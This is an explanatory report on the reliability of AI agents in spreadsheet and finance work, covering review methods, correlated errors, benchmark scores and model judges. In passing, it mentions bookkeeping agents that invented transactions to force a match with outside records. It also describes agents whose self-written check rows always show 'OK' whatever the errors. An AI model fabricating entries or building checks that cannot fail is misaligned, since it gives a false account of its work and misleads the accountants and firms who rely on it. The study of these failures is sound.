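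The checking agent in SheetCompass caught a mistake that would not have caused a crash. The task was to calculate revenue after a discount, and the discount cell held 0.15. The system first treated this as an amount of money and computed quantity × price − 0.15, which gives $199.85 on an order of ten items at $20. The checking agent flagged that a 15-cent discount made no business sense, and the system changed the formula to quantity × price × (1 − 0.15), which gives $170.

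A second round of checking and correction improved results in a study by He and colleagues, but a third and fourth left them flat or slightly worse, partly because the agents began to make unhelpful edits.

It is hard to say how much staged checks help on long jobs in large workbooks. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which a separate component reads the finished cells back. The paper's baseline is a leaderboard score of 80.25% for the same model with a three-line prompt. The two systems differ in much more than the read-back, so comparing them can't show how much the read-back helps.

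A person can also check the work at each stage. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas. It explains the change, shows the formula, and lets the user correct just that step. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one short task with PISTA and another with a version that did everything at once.

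With PISTA, participants gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done and felt more in control. They noticed an average of 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 without it. But they completed almost the same share of the requirements, 53% with PISTA and 50% without. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in the decisions as the agent makes them. Their results suggest that this improves people's understanding, but don't yet show that it improves the workbook. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could cancel some of the benefit.

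### Doing the job several times

A company could have an agent do the whole job several times and compare the results. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of giving the right profit, a majority of five attempts would be right 94% of the time, but attempts at the same task are far from independent.

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had agents complete 45 audit workpapers, which are spreadsheets that record what an auditor tested and concluded. Each agent tried each workpaper eight times. The best model passed 69.17% of its attempts, and it passed all eight on 44.44% of the workpapers. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of them. It therefore passed 20 of the workpapers every time, and passed about 45% of its attempts at the other 25.

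Where the attempts disagree, comparing them gives a useful warning, since they can't all be right. Agreement tells the company less, because every attempt may contain the same mistake. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much N attempts are worth:

effective attempts = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If it is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. The paper also reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not make the errors less alike.

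Reasoning can make agreement even more misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two separate wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among models used as judges. Three leading judges from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent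 judges would have.

These tests mostly cover short answers, but agents share mistakes in workbooks too. In MBABench-2.0, seven agents misread the same question and gave the same wrong figure, so any two of them would have confirmed each other's answer.

Repetition is more useful for finding faults than for voting on answers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 of the errors, and together they found 93. Pooling works here because one reviewer's correct finding counts even if the others miss it. But someone then has to separate the real faults from the false alarms, and Litvak did not count the false alarms. In all seven errors that every reviewer missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

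### Checks that can't fail

Many agents add checks to a workbook, usually a row that compares two totals and displays "OK" if they match. A balance check can only detect an error that affects one side of the balance sheet and not the other. An unrecorded cost raises profit and cash by the same amount, so the balance sheet still balances, as it did on all 3,653 days of the daily forecast in MBABench-2.0 despite being wrong.

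Some checks can't detect errors because they always pass. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest figures for those years, which is true of any average. Suppose the five figures were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, but the agent had typed the last one as 1,200. The forecast would be 316 instead of 100, and the check would still pass, because 316 is between 80 and 1,200.

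Other checks stop working when something breaks. In another workbook, Grok 4.6 summarised a column of checks with this formula:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The summary formula counts the cells that show "FAIL" and displays "OK" if there are none. But a check that refers to a broken formula shows an error value such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the summary formula doesn't count it. All 24 checks could return errors and the summary would still show "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found the same fault in dozens of workbooks by several agents. The remedy is to count the cells that show "OK" and require that number to equal the number of checks.

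A check is much stronger when it compares the workbook with a record the agent didn't make. The firm's 2026 revenue should match its published accounts, its loan balance should match the bank's letter, and the growth rate should match the right row of the market report. If the agent copied the growth rate from the wrong row, the workbook would pass every internal test but fail this last check. No outside record exists for profit in 2030, so a reviewer can compare only the forecast's inputs with outside records and has to inspect the formulas separately. The comparison also doesn't work if someone forces the match, as the bookkeeping agents did when they invented transactions.

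*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how well an AI reviewer uses an outside record. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' official filings, and it could look up the filings one line at a time. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked everything and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

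The reviewer behaved sensibly given its instructions. Lijo had told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups would then take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours means an average loss of 18 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the only errors that got through were ones it hadn't looked for.

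### What people find when they inspect a spreadsheet

People are the usual safeguard, but they are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In experiments, they get about 3.9% of cells wrong when building a spreadsheet but find only about 60% of the errors when inspecting one. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of spotting an error would together have found 95%, so people's blind spots overlap too, but only partly.

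Most of these experiments used planted errors, which might be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 errors that people had made naturally. Inspectors, who didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained errors, found 56% of the errors. Two programs designed to flag suspicious cells found almost none. The programs did best on slips in carrying out a correct plan, but found less than 2% of those.

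Panko cites a study in which people who knew spreadsheets well inspected them faster but found no more errors. Inspection speed and fatigue matter more than experience. Software companies that inspect code line by line get the best results at about 100 lines an hour, and the number of errors found drops sharply after the first hour.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that inspectors find close to 90% of typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas, but far fewer of the logic errors, errors in long formulas, and omissions. The strongest agents rarely make the kinds that are easy to find. They mostly misread instructions or misjudge conventions, and some put their logic in long nested formulas. A person who inspects an agent's workbook may therefore find less than the usual 60% of errors.

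*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) predicts a similar shift. AI may reduce small slips such as mistyped formulas, but it can also introduce an error and repeat it consistently. Such an error is harder to notice because reviewers often find a faulty formula by seeing that it differs from its neighbours.

These figures also apply only if people inspect the workbook. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, participants did very little testing. Evaluators later found errors in the formulas the participants had accepted.

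### Why some errors cost more to find

Suppose an agent has filled in 300 loans on the Debt sheet, and a reviewer has an hour to check it. How long it takes to find an error depends heavily on the kind of error.

| Fault | How to find it | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| One loan's interest shows #REF! | Have Excel select every cell with an error | A few seconds |
| One loan's rate is 6% but the contract says 7% | Compare each row with its contract | Up to 300 comparisons |
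| One loan is missing | Take each contract and look for it on the sheet | Up to 300 searches, plus finding a complete set of contracts |

At a minute per comparison, finding the wrong rate could take five hours. A 6% rate doesn't look odd, so the reviewer can't narrow the search by looking at the sheet. Checking a random sample of 30 loans would take half an hour but would catch a single wrong rate only one time in ten.

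A missing loan is even harder to catch, because the reviewer could compare all 300 rows with their contracts and find every one correct, as with the missing tenancies in *GDP.xlsx*. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from a list that the agent didn't produce. Omissions are also common in people's work. In one experiment that Panko reports, omissions made up 31% of all errors.

An agent can make its work faster to check by recording where each number came from. If the sheet listed the contract and page for every rate, a comparison might take 20 seconds instead of a minute, and checking all 300 would take less than two hours. These references would not help a reviewer find the missing loan.

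### When does checking cancel the time saved?

Suppose a job takes an analyst H minutes by hand. With an agent, somebody spends L minutes writing the request and waiting, then V minutes reviewing the result. There is a chance q that the workbook needs repairs, which take R minutes. The time saved is

H − (L + V + qR)

Suppose a job takes five hours by hand, writing the request and waiting for the agent take 20 minutes, and half of the workbooks need an hour of repairs. Before any review, the agent saves an average of 250 minutes per workbook (300 − 20 − 30). If review takes longer than that, it cancels the saving.

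If the workbook has 200 unique formulas and a reviewer can inspect 100 an hour, as with code, the result depends on how many people inspect it:

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Request and wait | 20 min | 20 min |
| Review | 120 min | 360 min |
| Repairs, on average | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 170 min | 410 min |
| Saved, compared with 300 min by hand | 130 min | −110 min |

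With one reviewer, using the agent still saves a worthwhile amount of time, but the reviewer might miss 37% of the errors, going by Panko's experiment. Three reviewers together would miss 17%, but the job would then take longer than doing it by hand.

This comparison is unfair to the agent because analysts make mistakes too. If the company would also have three people inspect the analyst's workbook, and that workbook would need the same repairs, then inspection and repairs take the same time in both cases and the agent saves 280 minutes. The saving therefore depends on how much more checking the agent's workbook needs than the analyst's. It may need more, since an analyst who built the workbook can explain it and already knows which parts were difficult.

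Review time also limits how much a better agent can help. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do the task. Even if every output were good enough to use, the expert would finish only 3.6 times as fast (404/(109 + 4.5)). Graders preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of cases. If the expert accepted that share of outputs and redid the rest from scratch, they would finish only 1.12 times as fast.

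Some errors get through any review and take time to fix later. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of faulty results to find how much time one faulty result can take up before the agent stops being worthwhile. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on a difficult task and were right 84.5% of the time. A group that had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes but was right only 60.0% of the time. The second group saved 11.5 minutes but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, and correcting a wrong valuation already shown to a client would surely take longer.

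Reviewing everything can be a waste when the work is easy and repetitive. Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent that drafted briefs in Lijo's experiment, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In one test, Haiku with a reviewer took 3.2 times as long as a stronger model writing the briefs alone, and the reviewer found nothing to correct. But a company can learn that review is unnecessary only by checking a lot of work first. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1% of its workbooks wrong, the company would need to check about 300 in a row from the same kind of job and find no errors. That is practical for a daily reconciliation, but not for a merger model that a bank builds a few times a year.

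### What accounting bodies and regulators ask for

British regulators and accounting bodies published several pieces of guidance in 2026, all leaving responsibility with the accountant. In March, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits. In June, the CCAB, a group of accounting bodies, issued a draft statement on ethics. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* notes that both documents keep accountability with professional accountants. The law firm Beale & Co adds that the March guidance stresses professional judgement in deciding how much confidence to place in an AI's output.

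The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives more practical advice in *Using AI with confidence* (Hearn, 2026), which tells members to treat AI output as a starting point and validate it against trusted sources. For a workbook, this means checking figures against the bank statement or the contract rather than relying on the agent's own row of checks. ICAEW's *Artificial intelligence in audit work* (2026) says AI could improve audits if firms have suitable safeguards, including a "human in the loop" who reviews the work before anyone relies on it.

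Accountancy bodies worry that the person checking the work will stop looking carefully. Ross Martin's *CCAB weighs in on ethical AI use* lists automation bias, the tendency to prefer an automated answer to human reasoning, among the risks the CCAB identifies. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and trust in the profession* (2026) warns that people who depend too much on AI become less likely to question its mistakes.

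Professional scepticism, the usual remedy, finds errors only if it leads to checks. Lijo ran a third set of 40 reviews in which the instructions again gave the false 3% error rate, but also told the AI reviewer to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the figure as unverified but looked nothing up. People may respond differently, but a firm can avoid relying on attitude by specifying which figures a reviewer must trace to an outside record and keeping evidence that the reviewer did so.

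## How well do test scores predict reliability in real finance work?

Two studies published in autumn 2026 tested the language model Claude Opus 5 on finance and accounting work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reported that it got everything right on all 20 attempts. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reported that it passed 11.3% of its attempts. Both results can be true, because the tasks and the rules for passing differed. But a finance director who knew only one of them would badly misjudge what the model can do.

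### Why agents may be better than their scores

Benchmark makers look for hard tasks. Garre and colleagues, for example, built *GDP.xlsx* from work that earlier models had got wrong. Suppose a firm has 100 regular jobs and its agent gets 80 of them right. That agent would score 0% on a benchmark made up of the 20 failures. If next year's agent can also do ten of those 20, the benchmark score rises from 0% to 50%, while the success rate at the firm rises only from 80% to 90%. Choosing tasks this way makes agents look worse than they are and makes progress look faster. The effect is strongest for the models that the task writers had used, and weaker for models that fail at different tasks.

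Progress has still been fast, so scores go out of date within months. On *GDP.xlsx*, Gemini 4 Argon scores 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the finance tasks in *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 23.9% of its attempts, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 19.8%, up from 9.0% for Claude Fable 5.

Another complaint about these tests is that a single flaw fails the whole attempt. A finance task in *DAYJOB* has a median of 57.5 criteria, and an attempt must meet all of them. Finley and colleagues also report pass rates under looser rules. If an attempt may miss one criterion, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 32.9% of the time instead of 23.9%, so only about 12% of its failed attempts (9 points out of 76.1) missed just one criterion. If an attempt needs to meet only 90% of the criteria, the pass rate is 58.3%, so more than half of the attempts that failed under the original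 rule missed over a tenth of the criteria.

The one criterion an agent misses can also be the one that matters most. In one task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund. Somebody copied a share price quoted in South African cents and entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. One of the 20 criteria requires the agent to advise holding the reports until someone corrects the price. An agent could find the error but say that the reports can go out once someone has confirmed the currency. It would meet 19 of the 20 criteria, or 95%, and the client might still receive a report with the holding valued $25.7 million too high.

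Agents in these tests also can't ask questions. In every *DAYJOB* task, the agent must work out its role from the files and give its best answer without asking for clarification. In *MBABench-2.0*, misread instructions were the main cause of the errors in 44% of the attempts with wrong figures, and a junior analyst could have prevented some of those mistakes by asking a colleague. But an agent has to notice that something is unclear before it can ask. In the fund task, GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing mistakes totaling $132,000, then wrote, "No other release blocker was identified." It hadn't questioned the share price, so permission to ask would probably not have helped.

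It is also unclear how well people would do, because Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure a human pass rate and neither *GDP.xlsx* nor *DAYJOB* gives one. A score of 38% would be far below human performance if experienced analysts passed 95% of the time, but much closer to it if they passed 45%. Strict grading would lower human scores too, since an analyst with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them only 56% of the time.

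### Why agents may be worse than their scores

Test instructions are often clearer than requests at work. The instructions that experts wrote for *Finch*, for example, are probably easier to follow than the emails they replaced. Finley and colleagues cite evidence from OpenAI's GDPval test, where GPT-5 did worse when the request left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Requests in the public part of GDPval average 337 words and usually come with at most one file. The finance requests in *DAYJOB* average 81 words and come with about 26 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date.

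Even *DAYJOB* is more orderly than real office work in one respect, because reviewers confirmed that the files provided were sufficient for the task. At a firm, the files an agent receives may lack a contract it needs, which might be in someone's email instead.

*DAYJOB*, like *GDP.xlsx*, excludes attempts that run out of time, but a finance director would count a workbook that never arrives as a failure. If one attempt in ten timed out, a reported pass rate of 38.3% would mean the agent passed 34.5% of all attempts.

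A model may also have been trained on the test files. The Enron archive behind many of the *Finch* workflows has been public for years, and a few of its email threads include the corrected workbook, so the training data could contain answers as well as questions. The low pass rates suggest that models had not memorised many of these answers, but how much any exposure affected the scores is unknown.

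Newer tests use different safeguards against models training on their tasks. Garre and colleagues keep 67 of their 70 tasks private. Finley and colleagues have published 50 of their 80 finance tasks and ask developers not to train on them. The tasks in *MBABench-2.0* were new when Poeltl and colleagues tested agents on them. They have since released all 101 with solutions, so high scores by future models will be harder to trust.

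### How often judges pass faulty work

Most of these scores depend on a model judge. *Finch* compares its judge, GPT-5-mini, with human graders on the same workflows:

| | GPT 5.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows on which the judge agreed with people | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Agreement if the judge had failed every workflow | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| Judge's passes that people rejected | 26.4% | 24.0% |
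| Pass rate according to the judge | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Pass rate according to people | 38.4% | 25.0% |

The judge's 90.2% agreement with human graders is less impressive than it sounds. The graders marked three quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workflows as failures, so a judge that failed every workflow without looking would have agreed with them 75% of the time.

The judge passed some bad work and failed some good work. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rates were only about four points too high. That is accurate enough for comparing a strong agent with a weak one. But if a firm used such a judge to approve individual workbooks, about a quarter of the approved ones would be faulty.

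The human graders also made mistakes. *Finch* describes cases in which the judge noticed that an agent had replaced formulas with typed values, but the graders missed it because the two look the same on the screen.

The judge in *MBABench-2.0* missed 3.4% of the violations that the researchers had planted in test examples, but 11.1% of the real violations in agents' workbooks. Testing a judge on planted violations can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be on real work.

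Suppose a workbook breaks three highly important criteria, one more than the rule allows. If the judge's errors are independent, it will overlook at least one of the three 30% of the time. It may also wrongly mark another criterion as broken, which would fail the workbook anyway. Allowing for both kinds of error, about 18% of such workbooks would pass the rule for highly important criteria. A workbook with six such faults would almost never pass, so the judge's errors matter mainly for workbooks close to the limit. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat their pass rates as upper bounds. When a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, regraded 303 attempts for them, its scores were 1.9 points lower on average.

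### An average says little about consistency

Suppose the director gives the agent a job that it gets right 80% of the time, and needs it done correctly five times in a row. If the runs are independent, the chance of five correct results is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. But an average of 80% over many jobs can come about in other ways:

| How the 80% average arises | Chance that five runs of a random job are all correct | Chance that a sixth is correct after five correct runs |
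|---|---|---|
| Every job succeeds 80% of the time | 33% | 80% |
| 60% of jobs always succeed and 40% succeed half the time | 61% | 99% |
| 80% of jobs always succeed and 20% never do | 80% | 100% |

In the second row, the chance of five correct runs is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 61%.

If failures are concentrated in certain jobs, a firm can run each job a few times, check the results carefully, and give the agent only the jobs it gets right. But if every job fails one time in five, a job that has succeeded five times still has a one-in-five chance of failing on the next run, so somebody has to check every workbook.

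The 2026 finance tests that ran each task more than once suggest that failures are concentrated in certain tasks, though not completely. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs on 13% of the tasks in BankerToolBench, while independent runs with its average success rate of 16% would all succeed on only 0.4% of them (0.16<sup>3</sup>). The best model in FinancialAuditBench was also far more consistent than independent runs would be. It scored 69% on average but passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the workpapers, so its average overstates the share that an audit firm could hand over to it. In APEX-Accounting, the most consistent model passed all eight attempts on only 2.6% of the tasks.

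For most of the other tests, this kind of reliability is unknown. Poeltl and colleagues ran each agent once per task. *GDP.xlsx* and *DAYJOB* use five attempts per task but report averages. The share of tasks that an agent passes every time can't be higher than its average, so it could be far lower than 38.3% for Gemini 4 Argon on *GDP.xlsx* and 23.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the finance tasks in *DAYJOB*, but no higher.

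Repeated test runs also use the same files, whereas a firm's ledger changes every month. An agent that closes January's books correctly in all five runs might fail in February because a supplier has changed its invoice format. Agents are therefore probably less consistent from month to month than they are in repeated runs on a fixed file.

### Where AI outscored accountants

Claims in autumn 2026 that AI now outperforms accountants come from Barton's study for Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four month-end scenarios simplified from APEX-Accounting tasks. In each one, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

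| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Range | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Scores on the same tasks had risen quickly, from close to zero for GPT-4o to about 69% for GPT-5. Mercor had meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models did so well alone that there was no room for improvement.

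This is strong evidence that Claude Opus 5 can do these four tasks reliably, but weaker evidence about other tasks of the same kind. If a fifth of such tasks were ones the model always failed, four tasks chosen at random would include none of them 41% of the time.

The accountants scored low on tasks that the task writers had originally designed to defeat models. The tasks included easily overlooked requirements that build on one another, so one missed number could ruin a score. The writers expected a junior accountant to get about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The participants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the companies, so they would probably do better at their own firms. Barton says the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out skills such as talking to clients.

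Other comparisons come from companies that sell accounting software. One of them, Digits, tested its own product, general-purpose models and people on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Five of the general models beat the human baseline, a first for the company's benchmark. Digits' product scored highest, at 97.8%, but still got 44 transactions wrong. The best general model scored 17 points lower and got nearly 400 wrong.

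In DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, the best of 19 models scored 66.0%. DualEntry later reported 84.2% for a newer model. Someone could therefore cite the same vendor's tests to argue that AI fails a third of accounting tasks or a sixth of them.

### Longer jobs and vaguer requests

Claude Opus 5 did so much worse in *DAYJOB* partly because the jobs were longer. A professional would need an estimated 16.6 hours for the average finance task, while most of Mercor's accountants finished each attempt within three hours. The agent also had to decide for itself what the job required. Half of the 30 model configurations passed no more than about 2.5% of their finance attempts.

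In one task, a furniture retailer wants to know whether to open new shops and how to pay for them. Its loan agreement limits its debt to 3.00 times its earnings. Grok 4.6 recommended opening one shop with borrowed money and calculated that debt would be 2.66 times earnings. Its analysis was consistent throughout, but it relied on an inherited file whose forecasts for five existing shops added returned goods to sales instead of subtracting them. For a shop with gross sales of 1,000 and returns of 50, that mistake gives 1,050 instead of 950. With the signs corrected, the new borrowing would break the loan agreement, so the recommendation was wrong.

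Qwen 3.8 Max made a similar mistake when comparing the costs of printing cheques in-house and outsourcing the work. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, so it used 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138, and it recommended the more expensive option.

Scores in one field predicted scores in another to some extent. Among the 23 configurations that passed at least one attempt, those that did well in finance usually did well in healthcare too, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But these configurations ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the leaders, the gap depended heavily on the field, with Claude Opus 5.5 beating GPT-6 Astra by 13.1 points in healthcare but only 2.4 in finance.

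Tests of other professional work also find that agents fail most long jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley benchmark of 1,490 assignments from 55 industries, graded without partial credit. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of all assignments and 8.6% of the hardest ones. Several stronger models have come out since.

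Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

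The November results also show that a general benchmark score can reveal little about how well a model will do in a particular workplace. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more on Epoch's own work. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps, including that benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. None of Epoch's work is corporate finance, so the exact scores don't carry over, but a firm could run the same kind of test on its own past workbooks.

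### What is known from real use

There is very little public evidence about how often deployed agents make mistakes in finance. The closest thing to a long record is Penrose's year of month-end closes, but that was an experiment with past data, and no company relied on the agents' books.

Much of the other evidence is about attitudes. DualEntry cites surveys in which only 14% of chief financial officers completely trusted AI to produce accurate accounting data on its own, and 97% considered human oversight critical. The surveys don't measure how often this caution is justified.

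MIT Sloan describes research by Xie and Choi on how accountants use AI. Xie divides accounting into "laundry", such as entering and processing data, and "poetry", such as forecasting and working with clients, and expects AI to save time on laundry that people can spend on poetry. This fits the test results, since models do best on short, well-defined jobs. A financial model with three linked statements involves a good deal of both kinds of work.

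National productivity statistics are also inconclusive. Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in the United States. This could mean that agents are less useful than their scores suggest, that people spend the time saved checking their work, or that most firms have barely started using agents.

A lack of public scandals is weak evidence that agents are reliable. Suppose agents build 1,000 workbooks, 100 of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 60 of those. The other 40 go out, and most of their errors look plausible enough that nobody notices. If somebody notices one, the firm will probably correct it quietly. Even a public correction may not mention an agent, because the accountant who approved the workbook is responsible for it.

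A firm could produce much better evidence by giving the same reviewers a mix of workbooks made by agents and workbooks made by analysts, without saying who made which. The reviewers would record every correction, and the firm would add any errors found later. Publishing the two error rates would also provide the human baseline that most of the benchmarks lack.
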